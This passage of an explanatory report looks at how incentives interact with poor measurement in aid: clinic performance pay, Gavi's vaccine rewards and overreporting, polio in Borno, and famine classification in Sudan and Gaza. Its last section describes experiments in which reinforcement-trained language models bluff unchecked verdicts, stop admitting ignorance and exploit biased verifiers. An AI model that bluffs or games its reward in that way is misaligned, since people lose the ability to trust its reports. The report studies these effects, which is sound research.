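The pilot in Tanzania's Pwani region, where outpatient visits to small clinics fell, paid facilities for reaching targets for the share of people who received a service, not for each visit. Every dispensary could earn up to $820 every six months, however many people it served. Some targets depended on the starting point. Where 21 to 40 percent of births took place in a health facility, the share had to rise by ten percentage points, and where it was already above 85 percent, the facility only had to maintain it. Other targets were the same for every facility, such as giving malaria prevention to 80 percent of women in antenatal care.

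Binyaruka, Robberstad and colleagues (2018), in *Does payment for performance increase performance inequalities across health providers?*, followed 75 facilities through seven payment rounds. In the first round, facilities in the poorest third of areas earned 43 percent of their maximum, compared with 55 percent in the richest third. By the last round the figures were 77 and 79 percent. The decline was uneven:

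| Payment round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between richest and poorest third, in points | 11.6 | 16.0 | 9.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 10.7 | 2.3 |

With only 25 facilities in each third, results from a single round can easily be misleading, and the findings would have looked much less hopeful if the study had stopped after the sixth round. Overall, rural facilities earned a larger share of their maximum payment than urban ones. Dispensaries earned a smaller share than health centres and hospitals in every round, and the difference in dollars was far larger because a hospital could earn up to $6,790.

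Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the design of the payments may explain why the gap closed in Pwani but not in Zimbabwe. They also point to Brazil, where clinics were compared only with others in similar municipalities and initial inequalities in performance disappeared. But these places differ in many other ways, and no study randomly assigned clinics to the different designs.

Paying clinics for improvement works badly when they serve few patients. Suppose 40 women give birth in a clinic's area every six months, and each has a 60 percent chance of giving birth in a facility. Even if that chance stays the same, the share of births in a facility will rise by five points or more from one period to the next more than a third of the time. With 400 births, this happens only about 8 percent of the time. A small clinic's reward therefore depends partly on chance. Averaging over several periods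 would help, but the clinic would wait longer for its money.

Coverage targets also require a population figure, which a count of visits does not. In 2017, 45 percent of Tanzania's districts reported giving three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis to more than 100 percent of their children. Gavi's *Annex* to a 2018 review of its performance payments attributes this mainly to wrong population estimates. If the estimate is too high, a clinic can vaccinate every child and still miss its target, so switching from visits to coverage could hurt areas with old census figures and many displaced people.

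### Countries paid per vaccinated child

Gavi is an international alliance that funds vaccination in lower-income countries. In 2000 it offered governments $20 for each additional child who received the three doses, beyond the number in a starting year. Governments reported the numbers themselves. They could spend the money as they chose, according to the development magazine D+C.

Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives*, compared official figures with household surveys. Official reports from 51 countries in Gavi's payment scheme implied that 13.9 million additional children had been vaccinated by 2006, while the surveys implied 7.4 million. At $20 per additional child, Gavi should have paid about $150 million based on the surveys, but it had paid $290 million.

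The gap between official and surveyed coverage grew significantly when a country joined the scheme, even after the researchers allowed for differences between countries and years. Official figures had also been too high during an earlier international campaign that set vaccination targets, so payments were not the only cause.

Sandefur and Glassman (2015), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, found the same problem in Africa and distinguished cases where a government misleads a donor from cases where local staff mislead the government. Their summary for the Center for Global Development, *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, reports that Gavi's payments led 41 African countries to overstate vaccination coverage by 5 percent. Official school enrolment figures also became more inflated when governments abolished fees and, in countries such as Kenya and Rwanda, paid schools per pupil instead.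 The figures had been 2.4 percentage points too high before, and the gap then grew by about 10 points.

Some evidence favours the scheme. *Performance Based Reward for Immunization* examined nine countries that auditors visited twice between 2002 and 2005. Reporting quality improved in that time, and vaccination coverage rose in eight of the nine. But the totals could still have been inflated. An auditor who checks a district's total against clinic registers will find arithmetic errors and missing forms, but would have to visit the family to discover that a nurse had recorded a vaccination without giving it.

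Poor measurement cost a district money in the opening example, but here it could bring a government more money if the funder accepted the government's own count. This did not help the unvaccinated children and could harm them, because a child wrongly registered as vaccinated no longer appears to need a vaccine.

Development Today's *GAVI halts reward payments. Study reveals bogus vaccine reporting* (2008) reported that Gavi froze the payments in December 2008. A Center for Global Development commentary warned against treating the study as evidence against performance incentives in general. Gavi later introduced a new form of performance pay, and in 2014 it moved to strengthen verification.

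The new scheme paid countries differently depending on their coverage. Laos, with lower coverage, earned money for each additional child vaccinated, so its small number of births limited the reward. Tanzania, where coverage was already above 90 percent, could earn $800,000 a year for maintaining it and another $800,000 if enough of its districts had high coverage. The second payment gave the government a reason to attend to districts with low coverage, but also to accept optimistic reports from them. Gavi did not pay Tanzania's reward for 2014 until December 2017.

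Official vaccination figures have not generally become more reliable since then. The World Health Organization and UNICEF adjust them after comparing them with other evidence. They lowered low-income countries' figures by an average of less than one percentage point in 1999 and six points in 2017, according to the Center for Global Development's *Routine Vaccination Data Is Becoming Systematically Biased Toward Optimism*. Its authors do not know why the adjustments grew, and mention that the two agencies may simply have become stricter.

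### Paying for the children who were missed

Gavi now directs money toward unvaccinated children. The *Health Systems and Immunisation Strengthening Policy* (2025), in the version drafted for Gavi's board, sets out a formula for cash grants from 2026. Half the weight goes to national income per person, with poorer countries getting more. The other half depends on how many children have missed the first or third dose of the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP) vaccine or the second dose of the measles vaccine. Fragile countries get an extra 10 percent. Children who missed the first DTP dose count as zero-dose children, meaning they have probably had no routine vaccines.

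This reverses the reward for inflated figures. At $20 per child, a country with 100,000 infants that vaccinated 70,000 but reported 90,000 would have earned an extra $400,000. Under the new formula, the same false report would lower its apparent number of missed children from 30,000 to 10,000 and reduce its claim to the money allocated on that basis. A government could now gain by understating its coverage, although the formula limits this by using three-year averages and giving half the weight to income.

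The number of missed children is uncertain where few people can count them. It equals estimated births minus estimated vaccinations, so a moderate error in either can change the result greatly. In the example, if there were 110,000 infants instead of 100,000, the true number of missed children would be 40,000 instead of 30,000, a third higher.

According to Gavi's *Fragile and Humanitarian Approach* (De Jonquières and Beecher, 2026), 34 percent of zero-dose children in the countries Gavi supports lived in fragile ones in 2024, up from 23 percent earlier, though part of the rise may be because more countries were listed as fragile. Gavi has kept cash grants for fragile settings stable while cutting those for other groups of countries by 20 to 40 percent. It also planned to spend almost twice as much per child on vaccines there as elsewhere. Other changes include support for reaching zero-dose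 children aged one to five, whom infant programmes have missed.

These are decisions about money, and results may not follow. allAfrica's *Gavi Doubles Down On Global Immunization Drive, Targets 500 Million More Children* reports that Gavi exceeded its 2021–25 target for introducing new vaccines but fell short on reducing the number of zero-dose children. Launching a vaccine is easier to confirm than visiting every unvaccinated child, but it is also easier to do, so the difference in results does not show that measurement determined where the effort went.

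### The cost of checking

Independent checks could have prevented many of the false payments. McQueston (2014), in *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification*, cites World Bank experience that such checks are not overly expensive. But they can be expensive in remote areas even when their average cost is acceptable. If a verifier's visit costs $100 at the clinic near a town in the earlier table, it adds 5 percent to the $2,000 payment. If a visit to the remote clinic costs $200, it adds 32 percent to the $620 payment. A funder that wants low administrative costs therefore has a reason to leave remote clinics out of the scheme.

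Risk-based sampling reduces the cost of verification. Verifiers visit only some clinics each quarter, and go more often to those with past errors or sudden jumps in their numbers. Some visits still have to be random, because a clinic that nobody visits will keep a clean record whatever it reports.

Sampling also requires a penalty large enough to discourage cheating. Suppose a clinic could claim $100 for patients it never treated, and that a visiting verifier would cancel the claim and fine the clinic. If one clinic in four gets a visit, cheating pays on average unless the fine is more than $300. If fighting or bad roads reduce the chance of a visit to one in 20, the fine has to be more than $1,900, which is more than the remote clinic earns in nine months. Few funders would collect such a fine from a clinic that poor, so sampling works least well in the places where full checks are most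 expensive.

Penalties can also fall harder on small clinics. Zimbabwe withheld bonuses when reported figures were wrong by more than 5 percent. One mistaken entry puts a clinic with 12 births in a quarter over that limit, with an error of 8 percent, while a clinic with 120 births could make six mistakes and stay within it. If a scheme applies such a rule to each service separately, it should allow every clinic a minimum number of errors, regardless of the percentage.

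### Payment without verification in conflict areas

Under a strict contract, a clinic that no verifier can reach earns nothing, but some schemes have paid such clinics anyway. *Performance-based financing in three humanitarian settings* (Bertone, Jacobs and colleagues, 2018) used documents, 35 interviews and 16 focus groups to study schemes in the Central African Republic, South Kivu (Democratic Republic of Congo) and Adamawa (north-eastern Nigeria). In all three places, managers sometimes paid clinics without verification when it was too dangerous to check their work.

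In South Kivu, local staff stayed during the fighting of 2009, negotiated with armed groups and carried cash to clinics at great personal risk. The scheme raised payments to the worst-affected clinics by 10 to 40 percent so they could treat about 20,000 displaced people for free. In Adamawa, where the Boko Haram insurgency left only 37 percent of health facilities working, the scheme paid for five mobile clinics that entered dangerous areas when they could and took the sickest patients to safer places. Officials there also set up a register of displaced people to verify services, and other aid agencies used it to avoid duplicating care.

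These cases show that funders can keep paying without verification, but whether they did so depended on who ran the scheme. The projects in South Kivu were small and led by a Dutch charity, Cordaid, which could change the rules quickly. In the Central African Republic, a programme with European Union money allowed more flexibility than one with World Bank money, which had a more rigid manual. The South Kivu scheme also entered two of its health zones when they were becoming more peaceful. It covered at most five of the province's 34 zones, and clinics elsewhere in the province had no such contract to adapt.

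Bertone and colleagues did not measure whether the schemes improved health or how many of the unverified claims were true. Paying without checks encourages the over-reporting that Lim and colleagues found. Until verifiers can return, a funder can limit the loss by paying each clinic a fixed amount based on its earlier work.

Start-up grants are for clinics that cannot yet earn fees because they lack a roof, drugs or staff. A manager of Zimbabwe's scheme told Kovacs and colleagues that clinics serving small populations had needed some funding for supplies and equipment before the results-based payments began. In South Kivu, the agency running the scheme provided such support in advance and bought building materials that clinics could not get locally, while residents supplied labour, sand and stones. An interviewee told Bertone and colleagues that staff later hid and protected equipment they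 had helped to pay for, while equipment donated to other clinics was sometimes lost or sold.

Cash grants are of little use to clinics that can't buy what they need. The World Bank's programme in the Central African Republic had a fund for improving clinics, but several people involved said much of the money went unspent because markets barely worked and skilled staff were scarce. They thought clinics there needed direct deliveries of supplies more than cash.

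## Case reports: hunger and disease where monitors could not go

The trials and payment records mostly cover places that someone could visit. For places closed to monitors, much of the evidence comes from individual cases reconstructed afterwards. A detailed case can show step by step how missing data led to unmet need. Such cases can't show how often this happens, because outbreaks that die out unseen go unreported and few people write about closed districts where agencies guessed correctly.

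### Polio in Borno

Only about one polio infection in 200 causes paralysis. Health workers find the virus by looking for children whose limbs suddenly go limp and sending their stool samples to a laboratory. In 2015, when Nigeria had gone more than a year without a reported case, the World Health Organization took it off the list of polio-endemic countries, which are those where the wild virus has never stopped spreading.

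*Finding inhabited settlements and tracking vaccination progress* (Higgins, Adamu and colleagues, 2019) reports that health workers could not enter 50 to 60 percent of Borno's settlements in 2014 and 2015, when Boko Haram held large areas. They could neither vaccinate children there nor check for paralysis, so the lack of polio cases was little evidence that the virus was gone. Officials assumed that so many people had fled that it could not keep circulating.

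In 2016, four polio cases appeared in Borno. The closest known relative of the virus had been found in the state in 2011, so it had spread undetected for about five years. One infection in 200 causes paralysis, so four cases suggest about 800 infections, and health workers may have missed other paralysed children. Nigeria went back on the endemic list. The false all-clear had hidden the need for a special effort to get vaccinators in, though it did not cause the gap in vaccination, because the insurgency had already shut them out.

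The polio programme then had to find out where people still lived. Its analysts used satellite images that show details 31 to 50 centimetres across, too coarse to show people but sharp enough to show grass. In Borno, grass quickly covers bare ground after the summer rains, except where people keep walking on it. If a village's paths and courtyards were overgrown, the analysts counted it as abandoned. They also estimated how many of each village's buildings were still standing and adjusted older population figures in proportion. For a village that once had 200 children under five and had lost half its buildings, they estimated 100 children if the paths were clear and none if they were overgrown.

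Four analysts took several months to review 11,927 settlements. By December 2017, they had judged 8,062 to be inhabited, 662 partly abandoned and 3,203 abandoned. Some eastern areas had largely emptied, as officials had assumed, but large areas in the west were inhabited.

Security personnel visited 1,631 of the settlements, and their findings matched the images in 84 percent of cases. The analysts had correctly identified 94 percent of the inhabited settlements, but they had also counted 37 percent of the empty ones as inhabited. That second error is usually less serious for a vaccination programme, because it wastes a trip rather than missing a village. The images also made trips into the most dangerous areas more productive. In the first round, planned without them, 64 percent of the settlements that teams visited were empty. In the second round, when planners began to use them, 32 percent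 were.

Higgins and colleagues estimate that by the end of 2016 vaccinators had not reached 337,411 children under five in Borno, or 30 percent of that age group. A year later the number was 157,256, or 14 percent. The table shows how the other 180,155 children came within reach.

| How children came within reach in 2017 | Children under five |
|---|---|
| Ordinary house-to-house teams, where it was safe enough | 40,726 |
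| Vaccinators with security escorts | 62,170 |
| Teams led by security personnel, where civilians could not go | 24,079 |
| Families moved to accessible areas | 53,180 |

These figures are rough. A settlement counted as reached if a vaccinator's phone recorded a position inside it during working hours, which does not prove that the children there got the vaccine, let alone the several doses they need. The last row assumes that everyone who left an abandoned village went somewhere accessible. *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication*, a report on Nigeria in 2018 and 2019, gives a higher figure for 2016, an estimated 468,800 children under five living in insurgent-held areas without health services.

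The programme also restarted surveillance without sending in outsiders. According to *Historical reconstruction of inaccessibility status in Local Government Areas*, residents with mobile phones reported suspected cases and helped parents bring the children to safe places for testing. Nigeria found no more cases of wild polio after 2016, and an independent commission certified the World Health Organization's African region free of it in August 2020.

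The programme had an unusually strong reason to go to such lengths, because an eradication programme fails if the virus survives anywhere. The hardest places to measure therefore become some of the most important. A ministry with a 90 percent vaccination target could have met it without the unreached children in Borno, who were only about 1 percent of Nigeria's under-fives.

### How analysts classify a famine

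The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, or IPC, is the main international system for rating hunger crises. In each country, analysts from UN agencies, charities and local institutions meet to rate areas from phase 1 (minimal) to phase 5 (famine). An area is in phase 3, or crisis, if at least 20 percent of its people are in that phase or worse. IPC's *Sudan* (2025) lists three thresholds for famine:

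| Outcome | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Hunger | 20% of households face an extreme lack of food |
| Malnutrition | 30% of children are acutely malnourished by weight for height, or 15% by arm circumference if the causes are rapidly getting worse |
| Deaths | 2 deaths a day per 10,000 people, or 4 per 10,000 young children, not counting deaths from injuries |

Deaths are often the hardest to measure, partly because even a fairly large survey finds few of them. A survey covering the past 90 days in households with 3,000 members in total would record 54 deaths at the famine threshold and 27 at half that threshold. Interviewers also have to move safely around the area, and if a whole family has died or fled, nobody is left to answer.

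If analysts have clear evidence that an area has passed all three thresholds, they classify it as a famine "with solid evidence". If they have clear evidence for only two, they can still classify it as a famine "with reasonable evidence" if the wider evidence suggests the area has probably passed the third. With less than that, they may leave the area unclassified, however bad it looks. The Famine Review Committee, a group of independent specialists, checks possible famines.

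### Gaza and Sudan

In August 2025 the IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) concluded that Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City, was in famine. The data on hunger and malnutrition were clear. The country analysts could not reach a conclusion on deaths, so the committee inferred from other evidence that deaths had probably passed the famine threshold. It considered conditions in neighbouring North Gaza similar or worse but recommended no classification because it had too little evidence about the people who remained there. FEWS NET (2025), a famine-forecasting service funded by the US government, considered famine in North Gaza possible.

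Israel rejected the finding. COGAT (the Israeli body that coordinates civilian affairs in the Palestinian territories) and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) accused the committee of misusing the threshold for arm circumference. Health workers can measure a child's arm with a simple tape, which makes the method practical in a war, but the dispute shows that a substitute measure can become the weak point of a conclusion. The IPC Famine Review Committee reviewed the data again and stood by its finding in *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (2025). As PBS reported, Israel's severe limits on access had made data hard to gather. Under the IPC's rules, any authority that keeps surveyors out makes a famine classification less likely.

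In Sudan, missing data affected both the map and the national totals. In November 2025 the IPC reported famine with reasonable evidence in El Fasher and in the besieged town of Kadugli, using special rules for areas with little or no access. It estimated that conditions in Dilling, another besieged town, were similar to Kadugli's but did not classify Dilling because data were lacking. FEWS NET's *Sudan Food Security Outlook* called famine in Dilling possible.

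The IPC estimated that 375,000 people in Sudan were in phase 5 in September 2025 and projected 146,000 for February to May 2026. According to the IPC, the number fell by 61 percent mainly because analysts could not classify several of the most worrying areas, home to about 841,000 people and including El Fasher, Kadugli and Dilling. Leaving these areas out has the same effect on the total as assuming that nobody there is in phase 5.

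It is unclear how much the lack of a famine classification harmed people in Dilling. A siege keeps out food as well as surveyors. A classification can increase funding and diplomatic pressure, but it cannot open roads, and people in Kadugli, which had a famine classification, were also largely cut off from aid.

The latest full classification, from May 2026, put 19.5 million people in Sudan in phase 3 or worse, according to WFP, FAO and UNICEF's *Risk of Famine persists* (2026). IPC's October alert, *Sudan* (2026), warned that drought was making conditions worse in Darfur and Kordofan. Surveyors in two South Darfur camps for displaced people found acute malnutrition in 38 and 30.8 percent of children, both above the famine threshold, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). International Rescue Committee's *War and El Niño-driven drought deplete food stocks* adds that child deaths in the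 surveyed camps had reached emergency levels. Surveys were possible in these camps, but the Center for Global Development's *The Coming Humanitarian Data Drought* (2026) reports that fewer than half of the child malnutrition surveys planned for Sudan in 2025 took place.

### Whether the counts run too low

Agencies and governments use IPC assessments to help allocate about $6 billion of food aid a year. Donors have long suspected that the assessments exaggerate hunger, because the analysts' own organizations use the results to raise money. *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (Lentz and colleagues, 2025) tested this suspicion with nearly 10,000 area assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023.

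The researchers first looked at the 20 percent line between phases 2 and 3, above which an area officially needs urgent help. Analysts put 46 percent more areas at 15 percent than a smooth distribution would predict, and 15 to 19 percent fewer at 25 and 30 percent. If analysts had been exaggerating to attract money, unusually many areas would have been at or just above the line.

Lentz and colleagues then examined 1,849 assessments for which they had the underlying survey data. Analysts typically have several indicators, such as what families eat, how hungry they report being, and whether they are selling tools or animals to buy food. The average of these indicators implied that 293 million people were in phase 3 or worse, but the analysts had counted 227 million, so by this standard they missed more than one person in five. Only a small part of the gap came from areas near the 20 percent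 line.

The undercount was larger where the indicators disagreed more. Suppose four indicators put the share of people in crisis at 10, 15, 20 and 55 percent. Their average, 25 percent, would put the area in phase 3. If the analysts distrust the highest figure and average the others, they get 15 percent, and the area stays in phase 2. Some analysts may also fear that donors will accuse them of exaggerating. Uncertain evidence therefore tends to lower the official count, as one would expect if badly measured places receive less attention.

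The study's main weakness is that nobody knows the true number of hungry people. The IPC trains analysts not to simply average the indicators, and analysts may have good local reasons to discount one. Leaving out any single indicator did not change the overall result, but the researchers could not say which areas the analysts had undercounted. They also found no undercount for phase 4 and above, where the guidance is clearer. All of these assessments had survey data, so we can learn little from them about places without it, such as Dilling.

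### Early warning after the 2025 aid cuts

FEWS NET, the Famine Early Warning Systems Network, began in 1985 after famines in Africa. Its analysts combine satellite images, crop reports, market prices and local knowledge to forecast hunger about eight months ahead, which gives agencies time to buy and ship food. In 2024 its forecasts helped USAID choose where to airdrop food in Sudan's hard-to-reach Nuba Mountains, according to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026).

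FEWS NET went offline in January 2025, when the US government froze foreign aid. Alex de Waal, a famine researcher at Tufts University, told NPR (2025) that the shutdown was like a hospital losing its X-ray machines. The website returned in June with a new global analysis. FEWS NET (2025) promised to restore full coverage over the following months and to fill the data gaps left by the shutdown. Devex's *FEWS NET, once USAID's flagship famine warning system, is back online* reported that control would pass to the State Department.

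FEWS NET's coverage shrank again in 2026. It had published nothing on Gaza since the autumn of 2025. In August it left Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen out of its outlook for food needs, and its page on Somalia had no updates after July, although about 6.5 million Somalis faced acute food insecurity. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former USAID official who heads Refugees International, told NPR that the U.S. government did not want its own system to document the damage from its aid cuts. The State Department said that coverage had always varied with need, access, cost and policy priorities, and that reporting on the three countries would resume in September. FAO's *El Niño adds new hunger hotspots* (2026) lists Somalia and Yemen among the places of highest concern.

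The United States froze nearly all of its humanitarian aid to Somalia in January 2026, after accusing officials there of seizing food. The World Food Programme (WFP) had been feeding about 2 million Somalis a month with the help of American money. By August it was feeding 350,000, on half rations. The freeze came months before the reports stopped, so the missing reports did not cause the fall in aid, but they made its effects harder to see. Similarly, the freeze in early 2025 cut off both aid and forecasts, so it is hard to tell how much harm came from the lost forecasts alone.

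The wider monitoring system is also weaker than before the cuts. The 2026 *Global Report on Food Crises*, a yearly count by UN agencies and their partners, has the lowest country coverage in a decade. Of the 65 countries and territories it set out to cover, 18 had no data that met its requirements, according to the World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* (2026). The World Bank estimates that about 44 million people in those places were in crisis in 2025, or 13 percent of the total for all 65. UNHCR's *Acute food insecurity and malnutrition remain alarmingly high as crises deepen* (2026) attributes the apparent fall in global hunger largely to the missing data.

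Much of the underlying information comes from WFP, which cut its household interviews from 1.1 million in 2024 to 800,000 in 2025. Only 18 of its country offices monitored hunger in real time in 2025, down from 35 in 2022. In West and Central Africa, only two of 18 countries could collect new data for the regional assessment of March 2026.

WFP has stopped monitoring some areas that it considers less vulnerable. This is reasonable with a smaller budget, but if conditions in one of those areas worsen, the agency may not find out until people arrive elsewhere looking for food.

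The Center for Global Development puts the cost of all WFP's data collection at about $30 million a year, or 0.5 percent of the $6 billion in food aid that IPC assessments help to allocate. The head of WFP's food security analysis co-wrote the article and has an interest in its budget, but the cost is clearly small compared with the aid it guides. WFP is also trying cheaper methods. It used mobile-phone data to find 70,000 newly displaced people who needed rations, and it forecasts food consumption a month ahead with a model developed with Google. Like a satellite poverty map, such a model still depends on surveys.

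### Money released on a forecast

Some funds agree in advance to release money to an agency when a forecast reaches a set level, called the trigger. The fund and the agency choose the forecast, the trigger, the sum and what the agency will do with the money. The agency can then act without making a new appeal. For example, allAfrica reported that the Ethiopian Red Cross activated the second trigger of its drought plan on 21 November 2025.

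The right trigger depends on the cost of a false alarm. Suppose early aid costs $1 million per district and prevents $3 million in losses if a disaster follows. Acting early saves money on average if the chance of disaster is above one in three, so the fund sets its trigger there.

Suppose ten districts face drought and ten others face attack, and two in each group will suffer a disaster. The drought forecast gives two districts an 80 percent chance of disaster and the other eight a 5 percent chance. The conflict forecast cannot distinguish between its districts, so it gives each a 20 percent chance. Both forecasts predict two disasters in total. The fund releases $2 million for the drought districts and nothing for the conflict districts, because no conflict district reaches the trigger. Each decision is sensible given the forecast, but the group whose disasters are harder to predict gets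 no early aid.

Most such schemes cover droughts, floods and storms, and few cover conflict. Satellites can measure rain over a closed district almost as well as over an open one, and forecasting a storm does not change its course. The spread of fighting is harder to forecast because it depends on decisions that commanders keep secret. A public forecast that an army will lose a town could also anger the government whose permission an agency needs to work there.

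A weather trigger can still help a country at war if drought is part of the crisis. In February 2026 Somalia activated its national preparedness plan for the first time, based on regular monitoring reports that use the same kinds of data as the World Bank's hunger forecasts. This released $50 million for early action from the Bank's fund for poor countries. A few months later, FEWS NET stopped reporting on Somalia.

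### Aid sent on expert judgement

Humanitarian agencies sometimes act without good data. In 2025 the UN appealed for about $4.2 billion for Sudan, among the largest sums for any country, although surveyors could not enter some of the worst-affected areas. The IPC has a rule on reasonable evidence so that it can classify a famine without a death count. In Borno, the polio programme sent vaccinators with armed escorts into places for which it had only satellite images.

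Within Sudan in 2025, food aid sometimes reached a larger share of people in areas of heavy fighting than in calmer ones. According to the IPC, it reached about a third of people in need in South and West Kordofan, where there was heavy fighting, but only 10 percent in Al Jazirah, a farming state that had become more stable. In Tawila, a town in North Darfur that took in many people fleeing El Fasher, it reached 90 percent of displaced people. There was too little food for everyone, and agencies seem to have put the most severe crises they could reach ahead of places that were easier to work in and measure.

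State averages can still hide conditions in places that nobody could enter. Kadugli, in South Kordofan, is one of the famine areas that the IPC described as largely inaccessible. People who fled to Tawila could get food and be counted, while those still trapped in El Fasher mostly could not.

Expert reviewers can also lower the classification of a poorly measured place. Country analysts had classified the Western Nuba Mountains, near Kadugli, as "famine with reasonable evidence". The Famine Review Committee did not find this plausible and recommended phase 4 instead, but warned that famine could follow if the fighting and sieges got worse.

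## Experiments that train AI on rewards covering only some tasks

Researchers can rarely isolate the effect of measurement in aid data. AI researchers can come closer because they can train copies of the same model on different rewards and compare them. The results so far are mixed. When rewarded only for mathematics, some models almost stopped declining questions that have no answer, while others became much better at conversation.

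### How a reward changes a model

A language model builds an answer piece by piece, choosing each piece partly at random, so it can answer the same question in different ways. In reinforcement learning, a training program collects several answers, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes a common method, GRPO, which compares each answer's score with the average score for the same question. Suppose a model answers a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average is 0.25. The right answers score 0.75 above the average, so they become more likely, and the wrong ones score 0.25 below it, so they become less likely. If all eight answers get the same score, the model learns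 nothing from the problem.

A nurse neglects unpaid tasks because paid ones take up the working day. An AI model's tasks instead affect each other through shared parameters, so an adjustment that improves its algebra can also make its letters better or worse. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the effect depends on whether the two tasks help or hinder each other, and researchers have to find that out by testing.

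Mathematics and code suit this kind of training because a program can check the answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), this program is called a verifier, and it compares an answer with a known solution or runs the model's code against tests (*Verifier Errors in RLVR*, 2026). No program can do the same for career advice, whose results take years to appear and depend on many other things. The value of a research plan may become clear only after other scientists have built on it. A good answer may also have to meet a need that the question doesn't state, as when someone asks which painkiller to take without mentioning that they are pregnant.

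For tasks whose outcomes are hard to measure, developers often use a reward model, a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people tend to prefer. It can score any answer, but its scores are limited by the judgment of the people it learned from. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) points out that the preferences of non-experts cannot certify expert writing.

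### Missing, noisy and biased rewards

A reward is missing if training does not score a quality at all. That quality then changes only as a side effect of other training.

A noisy reward contains random errors. If a verifier gives the wrong verdict 10 percent of the time, right answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong answers earn 0.1, so training still moves in the right direction, but more slowly.

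A biased reward makes the same kind of error every time. If the tests for a program never try an empty list, code that crashes on empty lists gets full marks, and more training with the same tests will not fix it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that even a complete record of the training does not help detect the wrong answers that a verifier accepted. It proposes auditing some of the answers independently. Gavi's auditors faced a similar problem when clinic registers recorded vaccinations that were never given.

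*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found, in a small artificial environment, that training with a biased verifier could reduce, preserve or increase the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The outcome depended on how often the verifier accepted the same kind of wrong answer on other questions. If the verifier rejects that kind of answer on most questions, the model also gives it less often on the few questions where the verifier accepts it. If the verifier accepts it on most questions, the model can start giving it on more questions.

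### Models that stop saying "I don't know"

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained three models from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. The researchers then tested the models on unanswerable questions, such as word problems that lack a necessary number.

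All four models declined unanswerable questions less often after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30 percent of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8 percent afterwards. Across three sets of unanswerable questions, the trained models declined between 0 and 16 percent of each set.

The reward explains much of this. The model scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, which is more than the model would get for declining to answer. The reward therefore actively discouraged the model from admitting ignorance on every problem it had some chance of solving.

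Shi and colleagues then replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the model for declining to answer them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 85 percent of the unanswerable word problems after this training. Its accuracy fell from 90 to 85 percent on school maths and from 57 to 50 percent on a set of competition problems. The smallest model hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30 percent of its training. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the altered problems and found that about 13 percent were faulty, so the new reward was somewhat noisy, but three of the four models still learned from it.

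The habit of declining questions also spread beyond maths. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from declining 9 percent of unanswerable factual questions to 99 percent. But all the tests with answerable questions were in maths, so it is unclear whether the model also began to decline factual questions it could have answered.

### When bluffing pays

Developers can also change the rewards on existing problems instead of adding new ones. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested this on school maths problems. A right answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0, and a wrong answer received a penalty. A model that is right 70 percent of the time averages 0.7 minus 0.3 times the penalty when it answers, so answering scores better than "I don't know" as long as the penalty is below about 2.3. The model kept answering when the penalty was slightly above that level, but with a much larger penalty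 it ended up declining almost everything, including most of the problems it could solve.

Their main experiments concern claims that nobody checks. In one, a model judges whether a short Python program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, and it earns a reward only if a check confirms the failure. If it answers "correct", it earns a reward without a check, even when the program is buggy.

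Before this training, one of the coding models found a valid failing input in 73.5 percent of its attempts. If a confirmed bug and an unchecked "correct" verdict both earn a reward of 1, an honest attempt earns 0.735 on average and a bluff earns 1. For honesty to earn at least as much as bluffing, the reward for a confirmed bug has to be at least 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked verdict.

This calculation predicted the outcome well. Bottman and Oblomkov tested seven combinations of model and task, and no run ended in bluffing if honest attempts earned more reward than bluffs at the start. Runs in which honest attempts earned only slightly more did move toward bluffing at first. Learning to answer "correct" on correct programs made the model give that verdict more often on buggy programs too.

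Most runs below break-even ended in bluffing, but some recovered because the model got better at honest attempts while it was still making them. To test this explanation, the researchers trained other copies with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. The average reward for honest verdicts was the same at the start, but improving did not increase it. In nine pairs of runs below break-even, all on logic puzzles, five of the models with real checks ended up honest, while all nine with the lottery ended up bluffing.

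Rewarding the checked answer too heavily also did harm. At three times the break-even reward, the two coding models recognized only 45 and 52 percent of correct programs as correct, down from 80 and 74 percent before training, because they had learned to call programs buggy too readily. At twice the break-even reward, both models did about as well after training as before. The drop at the higher reward is another example of the multitask problem, in which a strong reward for one task harms performance on another.

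The bluffing models could still tell the cases apart. In the logic puzzles, a simple statistical classifier could separate true from false claims using the models' internal activity. Training had mainly changed what the models reported. The models were small, and the researchers deliberately rewarded unproved claims, so the experiments show how bluffing can arise but not how common it is in ordinary training.

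### Confidence in wrong answers

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with a reward only for right answers, and tested it on five sets of such problems. They measured its confidence both from the probabilities it assigned to its own words and from the confidence it stated when asked.

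| | Word probabilities, before | Word probabilities, after | Stated confidence, before | Stated confidence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 49.0% | 60.4% | 46.4% | 57.4% |
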